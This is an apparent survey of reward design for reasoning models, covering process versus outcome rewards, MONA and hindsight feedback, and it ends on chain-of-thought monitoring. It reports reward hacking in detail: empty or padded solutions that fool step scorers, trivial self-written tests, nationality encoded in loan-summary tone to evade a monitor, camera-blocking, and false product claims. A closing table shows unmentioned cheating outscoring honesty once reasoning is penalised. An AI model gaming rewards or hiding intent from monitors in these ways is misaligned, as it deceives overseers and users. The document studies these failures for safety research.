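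The policy started either from a prompt with five worked examples or from fine-tuning on thousands of human solutions. Reinforcement learning then ran for five rounds. In each round the policy wrote 96 candidates, a filter chose which to keep, and the policy learned to imitate those. The researchers compared three filters:

- The final-answer filter kept solutions that reached the right answer.
- The outcome filter kept the solution that scored highest with a reward model trained only on whether answers were right.
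- The step filter used a PRM trained on human marks. It compared 96 versions of the next step, kept the best one and continued from there.

At test time, each system again wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, final-answer filter | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
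| Human solutions only | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions, final-answer filter | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Five examples, final-answer filter | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Five examples, outcome filter | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, outcome filter | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, step filter | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers alone gave nearly the same final-answer error as imitating human solutions, but much worse reasoning. In one example, the model got the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

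The step filter was no better than the outcome filter. The difference between 3.4 and 3.8 is not meaningful, because the PRM system's 3.8 falls to 0.5 if both markers have to agree on an error and rises to 7.1 if one is enough. When the policy had to give a single answer without selection, the outcome filter did better, with an error of 31.2% against 34.4%.

The two reward models also had much in common. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human step marks 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suggest that spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. In school arithmetic, a bad step also rarely leads to a right answer, so the two kinds of label mostly coincide. The researchers warn that this may not hold in other subjects. The process reward model began as a copy of the outcome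 reward model and then learned from only 1,560 marked solutions.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, returned to the question with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more human feedback. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The resulting process reward model (PRM) scored a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step was correct. When it chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat a majority vote and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the vote.

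This comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The researchers therefore trained three series of smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human labelers. One series learned from the PRM's labels for individual steps, another from its labels for whole solutions, and the third from whether the final answers were correct. Step labels produced the best reward model at every amount of data.

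Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on step scores. At each scale, they used one fixed model to write all the solutions, and they left reinforcement learning to later work. Their result shows that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions, but people have often cited it as evidence for training a policy on step scores.

Selection can only pick from what the generator already writes. Suppose a PRM gives a perfect score to an absurd text that the generator produces once in a million attempts. A pool of 1,860 candidates will contain that text about 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would make the text more likely each time it was sampled, and could eventually make it the usual answer. Multiplying step scores also gives a small advantage to solutions with fewer steps. This is harmless when the generator always writes a full solution, but a policy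 in training can learn to write fewer steps to raise its score.

### A gain from exact step checks

In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested step rewards in a setting where the marks were always right. A program generated arithmetic word problems from a graph of quantities, each calculated from others. It could then compare a model's solution with the graph and check every quantity. The models were tiny, with 100 million parameters, and had learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve. The reward was a weighted sum:

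$$R=\alpha R_{\text{answer}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{steps}}$$

R_answer is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_steps is the share of the required quantities that the solution derives correctly. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, adding step checks raised the first-attempt success rate by 4–5%. The best weighting of the two put 80% on R_steps. A stricter rule, which rewarded the answer only if every step was right, also helped substantially.

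In this experiment, a solution counts as a success only if its answer and all its steps are right. The step reward, unlike the answer-only reward, therefore trained the model on the correctness of steps, which is part of what the test measured. The gain shows that exact step checks can improve reasoning, but not how much they improved final answers.

R_steps also divides by the number of quantities the problem requires, so the policy can't raise its score by splitting one calculation into five or by leaving out the difficult quantities.

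### Step rewards that made no difference

A month earlier, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* that none of the many step rewards they tried gave a useful signal. This held for three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two tasks that required long chains of deduction. In one task, the model had to calculate the price of a restaurant dish from a list of price comparisons, or answer "Unknown" if a necessary comparison was missing. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags, and scored the steps with a language-model judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, or with a measure of the model's own uncertainty. They also varied how they combined the step reward with the answer reward. The paper gives no figures for these attempts.

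Checking intermediate values by rule resembles the method that Zhang and colleagues found helpful. The results most likely differ because of the models' starting ability. Before training, the three models solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price problems. Training on final answers also failed on this task. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for exactly half the problems.

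Showing the models successful reasoning worked. When Liu and colleagues added a correct solution to each group of attempts, overall accuracy on the price task rose from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model. Starting with easier problems also worked for two of the three models. These results suggest that the models mainly lacked examples of success, which marks on failed attempts did not supply.

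DeepSeek-AI reported in 2025 that it had also tried PRMs while developing R1 but dropped them for three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps. Judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without doing the task better, while retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek-AI still thought PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits the result of Lightman and colleagues, but it found that their benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra compute. A program could check the answers to R1's main reasoning tasks with little compute, so a PRM had less to add there than it might in a subject without such checks.

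### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, showed that training can go badly when a PRM is the only reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, once with each of two open PRMs.

| | Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A step score estimates | Chance of eventual success | Whether the step is correct |
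| Score for the whole solution | Score of the last step | Lowest step score |
| Score after training | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 3–4% at best | 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate, flawed reasoning | One empty sentence |

The paper's abstract reports scores above 0.9 and accuracy below 4% for the two runs combined. In the Qwen run, the policy reached a perfect score within 100 training steps by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a PRM that checks for errors is right to pass it. Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step removes the incentive to add easy steps, but the policy can then score well by making no claims.

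The Qwen PRM judges steps well and beat GPT-4o on ProcessBench. The failure came from using a correctness score as a measure of progress, and more accurate marking of individual steps would not have prevented it.

In the Skywork run, the scorer predicted success for solutions that nearly always failed. To find out why, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions had scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. The rest survived rewording, but it can't reflect much improvement in reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The researchers also showed that searching for adversarial text could raise some PRMs' scores on flawed solutions.

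The policy in these runs was a small model that solves almost no AIME problems, so training had very little good reasoning to reinforce and could raise the score only by other means. A stronger policy might have improved for a while before it found the same shortcuts, but the empty sentence would still have earned a perfect score.

### Three exploits and the formulas behind them

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy that exploited the reward even though it could solve many of the problems it was given. Their PRM writes out a check of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution. It scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, against 36.4 for the small Skywork PRM. The team tried several ways of turning the PRM's output into a reward, and the policy exploited each one differently.

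**Appended solutions.** The simplest reward was the PRM's verdict y on the whole response, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The PRM based its verdict on the added problem and output 1. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy on competition tests fell almost to zero. With a reward model that gave only a verdict, without checking steps, the same thing happened after about 400 steps. The whole-solution verdict caused the exploit, not the step scores. Accepting only responses with a single final answer and nothing after it stopped the exploit.

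**Inflated step counts.** The next reward added the share of steps marked correct. If a solution has n steps and the PRM marks k of them correct,

$$R=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

The policy chooses the number of steps, n, so it can make a mistake count for less by splitting easy arithmetic into more steps. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later. If two steps are wrong in both versions, the longer one earns about 0.02 more. This difference matters when all 16 attempts at a problem get the same verdict, because then only the step share separates them, and GRPO's normalisation turns small differences into strong training signals.

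With a third method, which the researchers took from earlier work, the policy learned to put its entire solution inside one step tag. The method gives each correct step a reward of 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. It then normalises each reward by subtracting the mean over all steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose all 16 solutions in a group are correct, and fifteen have ten steps while one has a single step. Each step in the long solutions earns 0.1 and the single step earns 1. After normalisation, the single step gets about +12 and each of the others gets slightly less than zero.

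The most successful reward in the paper's main comparison was the PRM's verdict on the finished work, with no marks for individual steps. With the format rules in place, training on this verdict gave an average of 47.4% on six mathematics tests, against 43.9% for training on the true answers. Checking each step still helped the PRM reach its verdict. On three of the tests, the policy averaged 41.1% with the PRM that wrote out its checks and 33.5% with the reward model that gave only a verdict. A developer can therefore benefit from step judgements without rewarding the policy for them, by having the judge examine each step before it scores the finished work.

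### Right answers reached by wrong methods

Final-answer feedback can also be exploited, because a policy can earn full reward for a lucky guess. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected 3,528 solutions by eleven released models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models judged whether each answer was derived or reached by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory and checking that it fits. The share of right answers reached by shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

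Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, making up 2.2% of all solutions on textbook problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written to be at the limit of expert knowledge. When the researchers told three leading models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer, reported accuracy on a hard subset fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy excluding shortcut solutions fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost marks had come from answers the models could not properly derive.

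The exact percentages are uncertain. Compared with human experts, the panel missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the true rates must be higher than the reported ones. That doesn't follow, because with those error rates the panel would overstate the problem whenever the true share was below about 30%. (The 2.2% on textbook problems suggests that false alarms are much rarer there.)

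A shortcut can also be sound reasoning. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is correct. The researchers count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test a different method, which matters for measuring ability but not for a user who just needs the primes.

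The paper also doesn't test whether final-answer training causes these shortcuts. The best evidence here on that question is still the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, and it is mixed. The policy that started from five examples and trained on final answers had a reasoning error of 19.8%, well above the 11.4% for imitating human solutions. But when a policy had already learned from human solutions, final-answer training raised its reasoning error only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which could easily be chance. In that experiment, final-answer feedback more often failed to correct bad reasoning than created it. Lower final-answer error also didn't guarantee better reasoning, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss bad reasoning.

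### Which differences could explain the conflicting results

No team has changed the main design choices one at a time, so any explanation is tentative. The policy's starting ability is probably one factor. Step rewards helped when the policy could already solve some of the problems, but failed in the price task and on AIME, where it solved almost none.

The rule for combining step scores also matters. In theory, adding up the scores favours padding, but other rules aren't necessarily safe. The table applies five rules to three invented solutions. One is a correct five-step solution in which every step scores 0.95. Another is an empty sentence that scores 1. The last is a 20-step solution with a wrong answer, in which two steps score 0.1 and the others 0.95.

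| Rule | Correct solution | Empty sentence | Long wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.75 | 1 | **17.3** |
| Average | 0.95 | **1** | 0.87 |
| Lowest | 0.95 | **1** | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.77 | **1** | 0.004 |
| Lowest, but 0 if the answer is wrong or missing | **0.95** | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule ranks the correct solution first, because it gives no reward when the answer is wrong. Adding an outcome score to the step score gives weaker protection. Under the formula that inflated step counts, a failed solution with 37 of 39 steps marked correct still earns 0.38. Zhang and colleagues also added the two scores and saw no such problem, but in their task a policy that derives every required quantity has nearly always found the answer.

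The strict rule is the safest, but it helps least early in training because it gives GRPO no signal when every attempt fails. An additive reward is most useful when the step checks are hard to fool.

Short training may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw no exploitation. They ran five rounds and restarted from the same fine-tuned model each time, so the policy never moved far from human solutions. They also kept the round with the lowest final-answer error, which served as an outcome check. Their step filter compared only alternative next steps from the same point, so a policy couldn't gain by adding steps to its solution. By contrast, the policies in *ScalePRM* and *Reward Under Attack* trained continuously, and most of their exploits appeared within a few hundred training steps.

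Developers can also keep retraining the scorer on the policy's latest work. In preliminary tests, Uesato and colleagues found that this made no significant difference when the policy started from human solutions, so they left the scorer fixed. Five rounds of training may have been too few to expose the scorer's weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues also kept their PRM fixed and suggest updating it in future work.

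Updating the scorer could teach it to reject an appended problem or ornate but false reasoning, if someone or something labels those cases correctly. An update would not teach it to reject the empty sentence, because a marker asked to find wrong steps would pass that sentence every time. To fix that, the developer has to change the question the marker is asked or the rule for combining scores.

### Using step feedback to divide up outcome credit

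In another design, the final result determines whether an attempt gets credit or blame, and step feedback is used only to divide it among the steps. Rahman and colleagues tried a simple version that used the PRM's verdict in place of the final result. If a solution's reward was above average, only the steps marked correct got credit, and if it was below average, only the steps marked incorrect got blame. This version scored 44.0% on three tests, the best of their four rewards, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

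However, it needed a penalty on the number of steps. Without one, solutions kept getting longer, and the PRM found few of the errors in them. The formula assigns no blame to a failed solution if all its steps pass.

In August 2026, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, developed a more careful version for agents. Their step signal comes from successful attempts at the same task and not from a PRM. Training works as follows:

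1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and GRPO gives each attempt i an advantage A_i based on its final result.
2. A separate language model reads the successful attempts and extracts advice, such as an action that has to come before another. It then keeps only the advice that applies to the attempt under review.
3. The agent's own model calculates how likely each of its actions was, with and without the advice. An action that the advice makes more likely counts as better supported.
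4. The method turns this support into a weight for each turn t and multiplies the attempt's advantage by it.

The weights must stay within fixed limits and average 1 over the T_i turns of the attempt:

$$\tilde A_{it}=A_i\,w_{it},\qquad 1-\epsilon\le w_{it}\le 1+\epsilon,\qquad \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}w_{it}=1$$

Because ε is below 1, no weight is negative. Better-supported actions get more credit in a successful attempt and less blame in a failed one. If no attempt succeeds, there is no advice and the method reduces to ordinary GRPO.

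Yang and colleagues compared several ways of using the step signal on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter agent:

| Training signal | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Step signal alone | 28.1% |
| Final result alone | 75.0% |
| Both, added together | 81.7% |
| Final result, divided up by the step signal | 87.9% |

The same signal was nearly useless alone but added almost 13 points when it was used only to divide up the credit. The method also beat GRPO by 1 to 27 points with all three agents on household tasks, web shopping and question answering. On the household tasks, judging whole actions gave a success rate of 86.3%, compared with 79.7% for judging individual tokens, averaged over three runs.

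Fixing the sign of the credit by each attempt's outcome limits the damage from a bad step signal but doesn't prevent it, because an action's average credit over many attempts can still have the wrong sign. Suppose attempts succeed half the time, so a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. An action lowers the chance of success to 0.4, but the step signal wrongly favors it, giving it a weight of 1.5 in successful attempts and 0.5 in failed ones. Its average credit is then 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15, when it should be −0.1. Training would make this harmful action more common, even though it received negative credit in every failed attempt.

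A smaller ε reduces both this risk and the benefit of the step signal. With ε below 0.2, the harmful action in the example could no longer receive positive credit on average. The August draft leaves the value of ε blank, so readers can't tell how much the reported gains depended on trusting the step signal.

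## Training experiments: approval before the consequences are known

Rewarding attempts by their final result works only if the result measures what the developer wants. An agent that writes its own tests, or that can tamper with the sensor that records its success, may get a good result without doing the work. Some researchers therefore want an overseer to reward each step before anyone knows how the attempt turns out, based on whether the step makes sense as part of the task rather than on what it leads to.

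### The case for judging steps by their reasons

Part of the case for early approval is practical, since a research programme may take years to show results but a person can judge a small part of the plan today. People already trust some work because of how it was done. For example, a reader relies on a review of whether iron supplements help because the reviewer searched for the trials, weighed their quality and combined them sensibly.

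The rest of the argument is about safety. Any result a developer can measure is only a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. If people approve each step because they understand what it contributes, a plan that works only by corrupting the measurement gets no extra reward.

Critics doubt that developers would accept worse results, since training every part of a system on the final result nearly always improves that result. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced ones that people had assembled from separate, understandable parts. A process with thousands of small steps may also be too complex for anyone to check as a whole.

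### How MONA limits planning

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They drew on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents directed by an overseer's approval. MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

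Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

MONA drops the sum over future rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_{a}\left[r^{I}(s_t,a)+r^{A}(s_t,a)\right]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still learn steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to. (Knox and Stone's agents that considered only immediate human reward were an early version of this.)

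Step scores don't give this protection by themselves. If an ordinary method adds them up, an early step still gets credit for every later reward it makes possible, including rewards from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes an agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer. The proof covers only the incentives that training creates. An agent could still take the first step of an exploit because that step happens to look useful, and a capable model might plan ahead for reasons that training didn't intend.

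### Easy tests, coded loan summaries and a blocked camera

The researchers built three environments in which an agent could cheat over several steps. In the first two, the agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and each attempt had two steps. In those two environments, both training methods used the same per-step rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted towards the first step.

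**Writing tests, then code.** The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The agent could therefore make the second step easy by writing correct but trivial tests in the first. (The prompts told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.)

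After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same test ten times. When it had to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. MONA's agent solved the same problem by calling Python's sort function. Over ten runs, the agents with ordinary training scored higher than MONA's on their own tests, but lower on a separate set of good tests. MONA's reward didn't encourage broad tests either, so the breadth of its agent's tests probably came from the starting model.

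**Reviewing loans.** The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised references to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

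With ordinary training, the agent scored far above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described one Welsh applicant, who had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant with the same details, it warned that she had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's reward fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no real difference to its reward.

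The penalty contributed little to the hiding. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality. The model was probably reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

**Pushing boxes.** The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants one box in the hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns 1 for every box in the hole, minus 0.01 per step, so it can earn nearly 2 by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

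The team released its data for this test, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates. With ordinary PPO, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of attempts and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also trained the exploit out of an agent that initially used it every time. In these runs, however, the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the overseer had perfect foresight.

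### Keeping results out of the approval

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, here in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Basis for approving a step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful it will be to the agent | Excludes good steps that the overseer doesn't understand |
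| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, does the forecasting | May forecast a high score without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Same as ordinary training |

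The language-model experiments used the second method. To test what happens when results affect the approval, the researchers returned to the loan task. They scored each summary by having a frozen model finish the attempt and checking its decision. The agent was still trained myopically, but it again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the frozen model to the rewarded decision.

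This rules out the rollout labels that many process reward models learn from, because those labels can also reward a step for setting up an exploit.

A commenter on *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post explaining the method, asked whether agents would learn to please the judge without getting anything done. The team replied that an overseer might approve a wrong click when an agent is booking a restaurant, but could see the history and correct the mistake on the next step. The agent would then be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The team also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that loads. This is a small exception to the rule against using consequences, and it should prevent many simple errors.

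### When the overseer's foresight is poor

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random noise to the approval. With more noise, an agent that looked only one step ahead failed the task more often. Counting rewards from several steps ahead during training restored performance. Even with a lot of noise, at least one planning horizon gave good results without the exploit, but the exploit returned when the horizon was too long.

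With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval. Longer horizons were safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A developer usually won't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so they would have to choose a cautiously short horizon and accept the loss in performance.

Random noise may be a mild test because it affects good and bad plans alike, whereas a real overseer's mistakes could consistently favour plans that sound impressive.

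Heath tried a learned overseer in the same environment. Two classifiers estimated how likely a step was to belong to an intended attempt or to a cheating one, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. The best run had no cheating but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may not have been competent enough to cheat. The classifiers had also learned to recognise cheating from examples, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

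### The same scores, without the cancellation

MONA's approval can use the same state scores as potential-based shaping. If the overseer scores each state s as Φ(s), the approval for a move from s to s′ can be γΦ(s′). Shaping would also subtract Φ(s), but Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so both methods rank those actions identically by immediate reward.

With shaping, errors in Φ cancel over the later steps, so the best policy stays the same. MONA leaves those steps out of the training signal, so any error in the overseer's estimate remains.

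The camera exploit shows why someone might want this. In a simple example, the overseer expects nothing good from blocking the camera and rates it 0, but rates pushing a box towards the hole 1. With shaping, and ignoring the small penalty per step, blocking the camera still leads to a task reward of 2 while the honest route leads to 1, so training eventually favours the exploit. Training with MONA uses the overseer's ratings of 0 and 1 for this comparison, so it favours the honest route.

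The same calculation can rule out a good plan. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that experts first took for a mistake. Suppose a move like this wins 80% of the time but the overseer puts its chances at 30%, while an ordinary move wins 60% of the time and the overseer rates it correctly. With shaping, the agent may learn the unusual move more slowly, but that move remains the best choice. MONA would train the agent to avoid the unusual move because the overseer rates it below the ordinary one.

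MONA's agents can still outperform their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action exactly equals the reward expected when an expert takes over afterwards, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert. That policy is optimal if the expert is, but otherwise it may not be. In the two-branch example of Jia and colleagues, the finisher always takes the worse second action. With that finisher's values as approval, MONA would choose the second branch and earn 2/3, more than the finisher could earn on either branch but less than the reward of 1 available on the first.

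Giving up the best-scoring policy makes sense only when a high score might not mean good work. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, because developers could still detect and fix most cheating. By September 2026, the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute had reported in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that modern agents often cheat, for example by hard-coding answers to automated tests.

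That makes a remedy more urgent, but MONA doesn't address all such cheating. An agent can still hard-code answers in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in their programming environment, where a penalty on long code discouraged it. They argue that cheating within one step is usually easier to detect and less dangerous, but their experiments don't test this. They also chose environments that would elicit cheating, so the results don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

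### Advice that sounds good until the results arrive

Judging early has its own risk if the AI can influence what the judge expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants and courses. A customer who asks for an 8K television may be delighted when the chatbot falsely says one is available, and unhappy only after buying the television. Training on the customer's first reaction would reward the false claim.

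They call the value a person expects after the conversation *foresight value*, and the value expected from a separate model of the world *hindsight value*. Write EU(s, z) for the person's expected utility in world state s with state of mind z:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^{H}}[EU(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}[EU(s,z)]$$

The first average uses the person's own beliefs, b^H, which the chatbot can change by lying. The second uses a world model's probabilities, P^W, which stay the same as long as the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input. The chatbot can still influence z, and therefore what the person decides to do.

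RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Its training data came from the following steps:

1. The chatbot sees a table describing three options, such as televisions. The customer can't see the full table and has to ask about features and prices.
2. The customer chooses an option or buys nothing.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
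4. The customer compares two such services, and the chatbot trains on the preference.

The comparison method skips step three, so the customer judges only the conversation. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes, and no people took part in the training. The model produced 10,000 training comparisons for each of the three settings. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

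Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit to a customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter chatbot on immediate reactions to its shopping advice, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their real benefit fell below zero. When they trained it on reactions given with hindsight, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

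The researchers then tested two versions of the 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people, half with each version. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate reactions | Trained with hindsight |
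|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People did worse with the first chatbot than if they had bought nothing. The two chatbots' initial ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no warning. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten answers, although the hindsight version did consistently better across them.

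The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On hallucination tests, which check whether a model makes things up, the original 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.44. Training on immediate reactions to shopping advice lowered the average to 0.43, and training with hindsight improved it to 0.50.

### Recognising a good plan or a good outcome

Farquhar and colleagues respond that flattering advice is a form of single-step cheating, which MONA doesn't try to prevent. They would address it by giving overseers better help judging individual answers, and they warn that feedback based on outcomes brings back multi-step cheating. They worry mainly about plans that the overseer can't follow, while Liang and colleagues worry mainly about answers that the overseer finds too convincing.

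The overseer has a different weakness in each experiment. The customers in RLHS couldn't see the product table. An overseer who could see it could have rejected the false 8K claim before anyone bought a television, without simulating an outcome. Hindsight helped by supplying information the customers lacked, but that information was available before the purchase. In the loan task, the outcome was a bad guide because the researchers had built the data to reward the use of nationality. Scoring summaries by a simulated decision, which is close to applying RLHS to that task, taught the agent to cheat.

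The choice therefore depends on whether the overseer is better at recognising a good plan or a good outcome. Hindsight feedback suits short advice about purchases or restaurants, where people can tell afterwards whether they got what they wanted and a simulator can predict this fairly well. It also suits agents whose success a program can check reliably. *AHEAD* (2026), for example, gives an agent corrective hints about the steps where a failed attempt went wrong. On the ALFWorld household tasks, its larger model scored 94.5, compared with 81.2 for GRPO using final results alone, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 67.2, compared with 46.1.

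Approval in advance is more suitable when the agent can affect how people measure its success, for example when it writes its own tests or can reach a sensor. It also suits decisions where the method matters as much as the result, such as loan decisions that should ignore nationality. But the overseer must be able to judge the steps. Research plans are difficult for both approaches because results may take years, and Baig and colleagues found that experts often disagree about which proposal is better. Splitting a plan into smaller steps might make it easier to judge, but only if the overseer can tell how valuable each step is without knowing whether the whole plan will work.

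## Reports from training runs: scoring a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write a long draft before they answer, known as written reasoning or a chain of thought. Process reward models for mathematics score this kind of text. Developers also use it as evidence of what the model is doing. A second model, called a *monitor*, reads the reasoning for signs that the first is cheating or planning something harmful. Training on a score of the reasoning therefore affects both the draft and the overseer's evidence, and it can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

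### Why a penalty can remove the evidence

OpenAI gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is worth reading. Training doesn't punish the model for what it writes there, so the model has no incentive to leave things out. Training also favours the reasoning that best helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the text contains thinking that the model uses. The first reason no longer holds if training penalises the reasoning.

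Suppose a coding agent's honest solutions pass the tests 40% of the time, while cheating always passes. A passing solution gets a reward of 1, and a monitor subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a cheat. The table shows average rewards. The last column assumes instead that the agent needs to work out the cheat in writing, so cheats it doesn't mention pass only 30% of the time.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, cheat hard to do silently |
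|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

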